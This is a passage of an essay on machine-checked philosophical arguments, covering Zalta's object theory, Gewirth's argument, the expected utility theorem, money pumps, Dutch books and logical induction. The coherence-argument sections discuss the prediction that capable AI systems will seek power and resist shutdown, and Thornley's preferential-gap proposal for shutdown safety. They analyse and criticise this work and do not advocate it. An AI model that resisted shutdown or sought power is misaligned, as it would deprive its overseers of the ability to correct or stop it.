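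The Lean study is also a good example of an AI contribution that readers don't have to take on trust. Anthropic's model Claude, working with Benzmüller, translated thirty Isabelle/HOL files into Lean and wrote the proofs. A separate program compared 548 statements with the originals and found them identical in structure, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs. Five results had no checked proof in the earlier study. The approach worked so well because people had already settled what the statements should be.

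### A paradox in Zalta's theory of objects

Gödel had died before LEO-II found the contradiction in his argument, so he could not revise it, but Edward Zalta was still working on his theory of abstract objects when Daniel Kirchner formalized it in Isabelle/HOL. Zalta distinguishes two ways of having a property. An ordinary table exemplifies being square, while the round square, an abstract object, only encodes being round and being square. In his theory, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

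This leads to a contradiction if there is a property K that an object exemplifies exactly when it encodes some property it doesn't exemplify. Take the abstract object that encodes only K. If it exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify. That property can only be K, so it doesn't exemplify K. If it doesn't exemplify K, then it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, so it exemplifies K.

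Zalta knew about this paradox, and his rules for forming expressions excluded K. Kirchner found that the rules still allowed a similar expression containing a phrase of the form "the x such that...". Kirchner and colleagues therefore stopped assuming that every such expression picks out a property. Expressions like the one for K are now grammatical but stand for nothing.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

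Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from what anyone who acts must accept. An agent, in his sense, acts voluntarily for purposes of its own. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose E.
2. E is good, at least by my lights.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
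5. So I have a right to them, which others have a duty to respect.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded his argument in Isabelle/HOL to show that a complicated ethical theory could be represented on a computer without gross simplification, rather than to defend the argument.

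They first needed a logic of obligation. In standard deontic logic, "it ought to be that p" means "p is true at every ideal world". This fails when someone has already done wrong. Suppose that Ann ought to tell the truth, and that it ought to be that if she tells the truth, she doesn't apologise. Suppose also that if she lies, she ought to apologise, and that she has lied. By the first two claims, she tells the truth and doesn't apologise at every ideal world, so she ought not to apologise. By the other two, she ought to apologise. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both obligations, so it makes four reasonable claims contradictory.

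Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which obligations depend on circumstances. O⟨φ | σ⟩ means that φ ought to be the case given σ. A function assigns to each set of circumstances the propositions obligatory in them, so Ann can have a duty to apologise given that she lied, even if she has no such duty at the ideal worlds. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) had already put both logics into Isabelle/HOL and compared how they handle violated duties.

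The "I" in Gewirth's argument needed separate treatment. David Kaplan had observed that "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker might have been somewhere else. Kaplan's logic evaluates a sentence relative to a context, which in this formalization consists of an agent and a world, and counts the sentence as valid if it is true in every context. Gewirth claims that his conclusion is necessary, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller interpret "necessary" as valid in this sense.

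### Premises that Gewirth had not stated

The argument as Gewirth gave it was not yet valid. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several premises, which they treat as partial definitions of its terms, in the spirit of Carnap:

- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case given that it is necessarily good for some agent.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be achievable. This strengthens Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", and they argue that it is closer to what Gewirth wrote.
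- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is not achievable in the actual circumstances.

The formalization defines a right to φ as an obligation that nobody interfere with one's having φ. With this definition, the proof succeeds. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so the first premise implies that they ought to be the case. The second implies that they ought to be achievable. The third makes this equivalent to an obligation that nobody interfere with them, which is what the definition of a right requires. Isabelle/HOL verifies the whole proof in under a second.

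Nitpick found a model of the premises, so they are consistent. But the model contains only one individual, so it doesn't show that the premises remain consistent when there are two agents who might interfere with each other, which is the situation a theory of rights is meant to address.

The third premise is doubtful because it implies that if a drought puts Ann's well-being out of reach, somebody interfered with it. The proof relies on "achievable" and "nobody interferes" being equivalent when it substitutes one for the other, so an author who wanted to allow for droughts would have to rework this step.

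### Does my claim bind me toward you?

The best-known objection is to step 5. Ann may have to regard her freedom as good, since she can't pursue anything without it, and she may even have to say she ought to protect it. It doesn't follow that Ben has a duty to leave her alone. An egoist can admit that Ben is in the same position and ought, from his own point of view, to protect his own freedom, without accepting any duty toward him.

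The formal version shows where the argument takes this step. In symbols, the first added premise is:

◇φ → O⟨φ | □Good(a, φ)⟩

Good(a, φ) means that φ is good for the agent a, but the obligation isn't tied to any agent, and the function that determines what is obligatory is the same for everyone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation here as instrumental, like the duty to take the means to one's own ends, but a few lines later it is a duty on everybody else. An egoist will accept the first reading and reject the second, and can therefore reject the premise without contradicting anything in steps 1 to 4. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the problems the provers found as minor. They were easy to fix, but most of the debate about Gewirth's argument has been over this premise.

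A related objection is that Gewirth relies on a hidden moral principle when he moves from "I have this right" to "every agent has it". The formal proof does answer this objection. It establishes the right for an arbitrarily chosen agent, using nothing about that agent except that it acts, and then generalises by an ordinary rule of logic. Someone who accepts everything up to step 5, as formalized, has to accept step 6, so an egoist has to reject an earlier step.

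The theorem also differs from what Gewirth said. He argued that agents are rationally committed to claiming these rights, whereas the theorem states that agents have them, and that this is true from every agent's standpoint. Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending Gewirth, held that the principle is as certain for any agent as the law of non-contradiction. The formal proof doesn't support this, because its conclusion is only as certain as its premises, and one can deny those without contradiction.

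This affects a 2014 proposal by Kornai, who suggested using Gewirth's principle to limit what an artificial general intelligence might do, on the grounds that a system that recognises itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. An AI that had never accepted the first added premise could violate those rights without contradicting itself. To apply the principle, an AI would also have to work out who is an agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller prove that anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is an agent from everyone else's, and describe this result as a kind of ability to recognise other agents. But the result follows directly from a premise that being an agent is essential to whoever is one, and it gives a machine no way to tell whether something is an agent.

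## The expected utility theorem and what it shows about AI agents

Gewirth wanted to show that every agent is bound by a moral principle, but an egoist can avoid that conclusion by rejecting one premise. The expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, requires much less of an agent. It restricts only how the agent's preferences fit together, not what the agent wants. Even so, some AI safety researchers have used it or similar results to predict that very capable AI systems will seek power and resist shutdown.

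### Four axioms and a theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of finitely many outcomes a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the initials EJT, states the axioms in this form:

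- **Completeness:** for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.
- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if we can give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, so that X ≽ Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility as Y. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

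The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to find the numbers, using three holidays. Suppose that Ann likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't tell us whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. By continuity, she takes the lottery if p is high enough and Bangkok if it is low enough. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, say at p = 3/4. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then

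u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

We still have to show that these numbers predict Ann's other choices. Suppose she is offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with the lottery she likes equally well without making the gamble better or worse for her. She now has a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise gets Amsterdam, and 3/8 is also the expected utility of the coin flip. We can turn any lottery over the three cities into a chance of Cardiff like this, and the chance always equals the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that Ann prefers a larger chance of Cardiff to a smaller one, so she ranks all the lotteries by expected utility. With more outcomes, the best and worst replace Cardiff and Amsterdam.

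The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4 and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. So the theorem gives us no way to compare Ann's utilities with Ben's. They might have identical preferences even if Cardiff thrills Ann and Ben only dislikes it less than the other cities.

People don't always satisfy the axioms. In 1953 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of one million removed from each option, so by independence anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance of one million. Some philosophers conclude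 that these people are making a mistake, and others that independence is too strong.

### What the Lean proof covers

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalizes the axioms and a proof of the theorem in Lean. Li proves that preferences satisfying the axioms have a utility function, and that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero point and unit. The proof works the same way as the holiday example. Most of the work goes into showing that the point of indifference exists. Li takes the set of probabilities at which the agent strictly prefers the lottery to the middle option, and proves that the agent is indifferent at the set's greatest lower bound.

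Li argues that mechanization made the axioms more precise. Many textbooks state independence as one rule: X ≽ Y holds exactly when the same relation holds after we mix both with Z. Li uses separate rules for strict preference and indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the textbook rule. A common textbook version of continuity requires some lottery over the best and worst of three options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Li instead requires one lottery over the same two options that is strictly better than the middle option and another that is strictly worse, both with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Li says this avoids trivial boundary cases.

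The printed axiom fails in the boundary cases. It applies whenever X ≽ Y ≽ Z and X ≻ Z, but it should apply only when X ≻ Y ≻ Z. In one of Li's examples, someone prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village. The printed axiom allows Paris to be both the best option and the middle one. It then requires a lottery between Paris and the village that is strictly better than Paris. But Li proves early in the paper that independence implies Paris is better than any such lottery. So nobody who prefers Paris to the village can satisfy the printed axioms, and the same is true of any other preference. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them, and its utility function gives every outcome the same number.

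Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is unaffected. With the usual continuity axiom, the formal statement would be faithful and the standard proof would work. As printed, though, Li's existence theorem is valid but implies almost nothing about choice. A consistency check like the one Nitpick ran on Gödel's premises wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the indifferent agent satisfies the axioms, which makes them consistent. A better test is to prove that ordinary expected utility maximisers satisfy them. Li reports checking this, but the printed code covers only independence, and an attempt to prove continuity would have failed.

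Li also presents the formalization as a foundation for AI alignment, with machine-checked guarantees, but the code for this part has larger problems. It defines an aligned AI partly by a safety constraint, described as avoiding catastrophic outcomes. The constraint requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery the AI likes at least as much. If the AI has complete preferences, the same lottery always meets this requirement, so an AI that wanted a catastrophe above all else would satisfy the constraint. Another condition is supposed to make the AI defer to clear human preferences. If we read the human's preferences in the same direction as the AI's, this condition makes the AI rank lotteries in the opposite order from the human.

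Li takes as an axiom that a reward model which fits consistent data has complete and transitive preferences. The axiom as printed is false, because a model can fit a single recorded comparison and rank nothing else. Lean can derive a contradiction from it and then prove any statement. The code meant to extract utilities from preferences contains a placeholder that gives every outcome a utility of 0. The sample output, with 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft, appears only in a comment. Neither the axiom nor the code supports a conclusion about a real AI system.

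### Money pumps

Even a flawless Lean proof would show only that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, it maximises expected utility. To conclude that an AI will do this, we also need a reason to think its preferences will satisfy the axioms. In 2007 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility has vulnerabilities that lead it to waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Both suggest that a sufficiently capable AI would remove these vulnerabilities and come to maximise expected utility. People call this a coherence argument.

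Its best-known example is the money pump. Suppose Ann prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, which violates transitivity. She has a vanilla ice cream and a dollar, and will pay ten cents to swap for a flavour she prefers. Ben sells her strawberry for her vanilla and ten cents, then chocolate for her strawberry and ten cents, then vanilla for her chocolate and ten cents. She now has vanilla and seventy cents. After two more rounds she has vanilla and ten cents, although in every trade she preferred the flavour she got to the one she gave up. Her strategy is dominated because another strategy, refusing to trade, is better in a respect she cares about and worse in none.

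This works only if Ann cares about nothing but flavours and money. If she likes variety, she may be happy to have paid ninety cents for nine changes of flavour. Thornley likewise points out that we can't predict whether an AI that trades in circles will change its behaviour until we know whether its preferences are about flavours or about sequences of trades. If we allow preferences over whole histories, we can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some utility function. The conclusion that an AI maximises expected utility is then easy to defend, but we can't infer from it whether the AI will seek power.

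### Thornley's objection

Coherence arguments usually rest on the premise that there are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems people cite and found none that state this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither does Leonard Savage's, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

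Money-pump arguments might provide the missing reason to accept the axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with such arguments for all four. But they rely on substantive assumptions, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete. If completeness fails, his arguments no longer support the other three axioms.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people hold that rationality doesn't require completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will strictly prefer either one if we add a dollar to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé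 egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. Completeness rules out this kind of gap, so it isn't a trivial assumption, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps. Suppose the agent has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. It may still take the album, but it then refuses the second swap. Thornley proves that this policy never requires agents to act against a strict preference if they know what offers are coming and can plan ahead.

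A commenter objected that the policy was too strict. Suppose an agent turns down a safe option for a gamble with better prospects, and loses. It should then be free to accept a slightly worse version of the safe option if that is better than what it has, but the policy forbade this. Thornley agreed, and restricted the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since the earlier choice.

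Gustafsson would object that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has. That is a plausible claim about rationality, but a prediction about AI would have to show that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. Nobody has shown this, and a system that remembers its past offers has a good reason not to ignore them.

### Replies to Thornley

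Some of the replies are about terminology. A commenter, habryka, thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly counts as a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that people may use the term as they like, but no cited theorem supports the premise. This seems right. Habryka also asked for a believable example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested a system that copies human values, including their gaps, and a system trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

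Charlie Steiner raised a more serious problem. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has to act consistently with its past choices, so it may come to look from the outside like an agent with complete preferences, especially after a long time. Thornley accepts that a wide enough variety of past choices would have this effect, but points out that it might take very long or never happen. For example, an agent that once chose the egg over the album must refuse the album minus a dollar, but it can still lack a preference between the album and a slightly better egg. So Steiner's objection may be correct about an agent with a long history, but we may learn little from it about one with a short history.

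John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Wentworth had earlier defended such preferences, but changed his mind. Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. They assign these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
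| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could agree to waive these vetoes with probabilities chosen to leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. Suppose this moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. John loses 0.1 in expected utility on the first change and gains 0.2 on the second, while David gains 0.2 and then loses 0.1, so each gains 0.1 overall.

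Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind are unstable, because an agent does better by its own standards if it commits to filling them. They don't present the argument as fully rigorous, and they list several weak points. One is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the agreement. Another is that John and David need to expect the same offers, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both.

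I think the example depends even more on the vetoes. The pair loses out because it refuses every swap between options it can't rank. An agent that made such swaps and followed Thornley's policy could move from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without ever preferring anchovy to mushroom. A theorem about which gaps survive would have to specify how the agent trades when it has no preference, which is the part people disagree about.

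The dispute matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to make AI systems safer. An agent that is indifferent between early and late shutdown will start to resist early shutdown if late shutdown becomes slightly more attractive, for example because the agent could finish one more task. An agent with a preferential gap between the two might still not use resources to bring about either. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would have an incentive to remove the gap.

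### Preferences as the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences should be so central to alignment. They criticise four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

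The first assumption is built into common methods for learning what people want. A standard model takes the probability that a person makes choice c to be proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where EU(c) is the expected utility of c. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. But people's mistakes are systematic. For example, they misjudge very high and very low probabilities in regular ways, and a system using this model may interpret such a mistake as something the person values. Choices alone can't even rule out that a person is systematically trying to frustrate their own preferences.

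Incomplete preferences also cause trouble in training data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply this data usually have to pick one of two answers. If one answer is kinder and the other more frank, a rater may have no preference, but the data will record one. A mathematical remedy is to represent incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions, where the agent prefers X to Y only if all the functions rank X above Y. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* proves a theorem of this kind in a quantum setting. Formal decision theory therefore doesn't have to assume completeness.

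Other objections are harder to answer by changing the mathematics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as circumstances change, so a record of preferences leaves out those reasons and values. The axioms also don't separate acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so someone who wants other people to suffer can satisfy all four. Finally, adding up different people's preferences requires comparisons between people that the theorem doesn't provide, as the example of Ann and Ben's holidays showed.

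They propose instead to align each AI system with norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected by the system would negotiate these norms. This would explain why an assistant should sometimes refuse what a user prefers. But someone still has to write the norms down, and "good assistant" is at least as open to dispute as "lying" was in Ann's argument.

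## Degrees of belief: from betting losses to logical induction

The expected utility theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given, but in most real choices Ann has to supply them herself. Philosophers call her confidence in a claim her credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Her credences should depend mostly on her evidence. But Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, found that mathematics can partly answer how her credences should fit together.

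The usual view is that degrees of belief, or credences, should obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three. Every credence lies between 0 and 1. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", gets 1. If A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

### A guaranteed loss

Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If she treats her credence in a claim as a fair price for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, she will pay $0.60 for a bet on each claim. Exactly one bet returns $1, so she pays $1.20 to get $1 and loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If both her credences were 0.4, she would sell Ben both bets for $0.80 and then owe him $1. A set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.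 A money pump exploits preferences in a similar way.

For the general case, let q_j be Ann's credence in the claim H_j, and let s_j be the number of $1 bets on it that she buys, which is negative if she sells. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives her total payoff in a possible state θ as

Π(θ) = Σ_j s_j (1[θ ∈ H_j] − q_j),

where 1[θ ∈ H_j] is 1 if H_j is true in θ and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes Π(θ) negative in every state. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of credences if and only if they extend to a probability function. According to *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026), the same theorem describes asset prices that leave no room for a riskless profit.

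Half of the proof is short. If each q_j is the probability of H_j, then the probability-weighted average of Π over all states is zero. Π therefore can't be negative in every state, so there is no Dutch book.

We can see the other half by drawing Ann's credences as the point (0.6, 0.6). The truth is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the credences that obey the axioms form the line segment between these two points. Ann's point is off the segment, so we can draw a line that separates her point from the segment. The direction at right angles to that line gives the stakes of a Dutch book, which here consists of one bet on each claim. With more claims we need more dimensions, but the argument is the same.

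### From losing money to believing irrationally

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) points out that each such argument has three premises, only one of which is a theorem. Of the other two, one must connect credences with bets, and the other must connect sure losses with irrationality.

Critics often attack the connection between degrees of belief and bets. Ann may be almost certain that she won't gamble today, but she would be foolish to buy a bet on it, because buying it would make the claim false. Wolfgang Schwarz gives cases like this. He also describes the package principle objection, that even if Ann would accept each bet by itself, she may care about the net result and refuse to complete the set. This resembles Thornley's reply to the money pump, in which the agent remembers what it has already turned down.

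Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that these arguments use preferences to derive a rule about belief, when preferences aren't clearly part of that subject. Someone with no interest in money can still have credences that make no sense together.

The theorem also doesn't restrict how credences change. As *dutch book arguments and consistency* explains, Ian Hacking noticed that if Ann's new credences obey the axioms, nobody can make a Dutch book against her at that point, however she arrived at them. David Lewis needed a different argument, with bets placed at different times, to defend the usual rule for learning from evidence.

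### Accuracy instead of money

In 1998 James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve bets. It scores credences by their distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. With squared error, where lower is better, Ann's credences do worse than 0.5 and 0.5 in both kinds of weather:

| Credence in rain, in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
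| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

In the drawing, (0.5, 0.5) is the point on the segment nearest to Ann's. The line between the two points meets the segment at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem Ann's score is larger than the score of (0.5, 0.5) by the square of the distance between them, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Joyce's theorem covers many other scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, he listed conditions that a measure of inaccuracy should meet. He then proved that if a measure meets them and your credences break the axioms, some rival set of credences obeys the axioms and is more accurate in every state. To turn this into advice, we also need a norm from decision theory, such as "don't choose an option if another is better in every state".

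The conditions on the score matter. If we add up plain distances instead of squares, Ann scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains, and no credences that obey the axioms beat hers in both cases. The usual objection to this score is that it rewards exaggeration, since someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would expect a better score from credences of 1 and 0. Most philosophers now require a strictly proper score, under which anyone whose credences obey the axioms expects their own credences to score better than any others. This requirement is reasonable, but it gives that guarantee only to credences that obey the axioms, and a critic of the axioms can ask why only those deserve it.

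Another problem with the advice is that the theorem gives Ann a reason to leave 0.6 and 0.6, but not to move to the credences that her evidence supports. Suppose her evidence supports a 60% chance of rain, so she should have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. If it stays dry, these score 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is worse than the 0.52 she would have got by keeping 0.6 and 0.6.

For all-or-nothing beliefs, the method proves less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) awards R points for believing a truth and takes away W points for believing a falsehood. If W is greater than R, believing two incompatible claims always scores below zero, so it is better to believe neither. But suppose R = 1 and W = 2, and a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose always scores 999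 − 2 = 997, even though those beliefs can't all be true.

### Checking coherence by computer

In *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, Doty (2026) used Isabelle to check a theorem closely related to de Finetti's. In the opening example, A is the claim that the NASDAQ will rise 1% by Friday, and B is the same claim about the S&P 500. A trader can buy bets on A for $0.40 and on B for $0.50, and can sell bets on "A and B" for $0.30 and on "A or B" for $0.70. These prices guarantee the trader a profit, though few people would notice. Buying A for $0.40 has the same payoff as selling "not A" for $0.60, and buying B for $0.50 has the same payoff as selling "not B" for $0.50. The trader is in effect selling four bets for a total of $2.10. At most two of the four claims can be true, so the trader pays out at most $2 and keeps at least $0.10.

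Doty's theorem generalises this. To prove that a strategy guarantees a given profit, it is enough to prove either a limit on how many claims in a list can be true together or that an inequality holds for every probability function. These problems are hard enough that Doty doesn't expect people to check coherence reliably by hand. Doty also says that the main contribution is not the thesis that rational people ought to obey the axioms, so the premises that critics reject are not part of the proof. One comment in the file is slightly too strong because it suggests testing for arbitrage by checking whether the minimum payoff is at least zero. Someone who buys and sells the same bet at the same price passes this test but makes no profit.

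An earlier Isabelle proof by Doty, which Thiemann announced on a mailing list, verifies a theorem of Patrick Suppes about arguments with uncertain premises. The theorem is that an argument in propositional logic is valid exactly when the improbability of its conclusion can never exceed the total improbability of its premises. Suppose Ben has credence 0.9 that Ann's answer was a lie, and 0.9 that if it was a lie, it was wrong. If his credences obey the probability axioms, his credence that it was wrong must be at least 0.8. With ten premises at 0.9 each, this lower bound falls to zero. So a valid philosophical argument can give little support to its conclusion even when each premise is quite likely.

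Recent work in Lean includes Ruize Chen and colleagues' formalization of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which *Lean Pool* (2026) cites. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their current credences in some claim are common knowledge between them, the theorem implies that those credences are equal.

Researchers also use Dutch books to test AI models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* looks for them in the probabilities that language model agents report, for example by asking about an event and its complement, or about one event under two descriptions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns the size of the best available Dutch book into a penalty, which is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent. Neither test needs an answer key, so both are attractive for questions that don't have one. But a model can pass and still be wrong,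 for example if it assigns probability 1 to Paris being in Italy and 0 to its being anywhere else.

### Certainty about every theorem

The axioms are too strict for anyone who is unsure about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rest of mathematics, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The axioms require at least as much credence in a claim as in anything that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Ann would reasonably give the claim 10% credence until she calculated the digit, and would then change her mind without observing anything new about the world.

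Ben can also make a Dutch book against Ann if he knows one logical fact that she doesn't, so she would have to know every logical truth to avoid every Dutch book. Hacking and Ellery Eells had both called for a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could meet, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one.

### The logical induction criterion

The setting is a market in the sentences of a formal language. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ), from $0 to $1, for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems, and D_n is the list on day n.

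A trader is a rule that produces buy and sell orders each day. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at some exact price.

A trader's holdings on day n have a value in each world that is still plausible, meaning each assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all of D_n true. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no efficiently computable trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

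For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the theorem prover publishes the sentence, and then gains 50 cents a day indefinitely. A trader who makes a thousand dollars and then stops hasn't exploited the market, so the criterion allows prices to be badly wrong for a long time.

The definition counts profits on bets that may never be settled, which is open to dispute. Suppose a theorem prover can establish "φ or ψ" but will never settle φ or ψ individually. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the prover publishes "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the definition counts a profit of at least $5. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* considers bets that pay only after someone verifies the claim. Under that rule, the argument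 supports only the weaker condition that, for sentences that can't both be true, the two credences may add up to less than the credence in "φ or ψ" but not more.

### Building a market that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their construction has four steps:

1. List every efficiently computable trader. This is possible because one can list all pairs of a program and a time limit, and ignore any program that exceeds its limit.
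2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down its trades so that it can't lose more than the budget in any plausible world.
3. Combine all these traders into one, giving smaller weights to those later in the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
4. Each day, find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Its total gain then never reaches $1, so it can't exploit the market, and neither can anyone on the list.

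For step 4, we can imagine raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The program searches possible prices until it finds some that are close enough to these.

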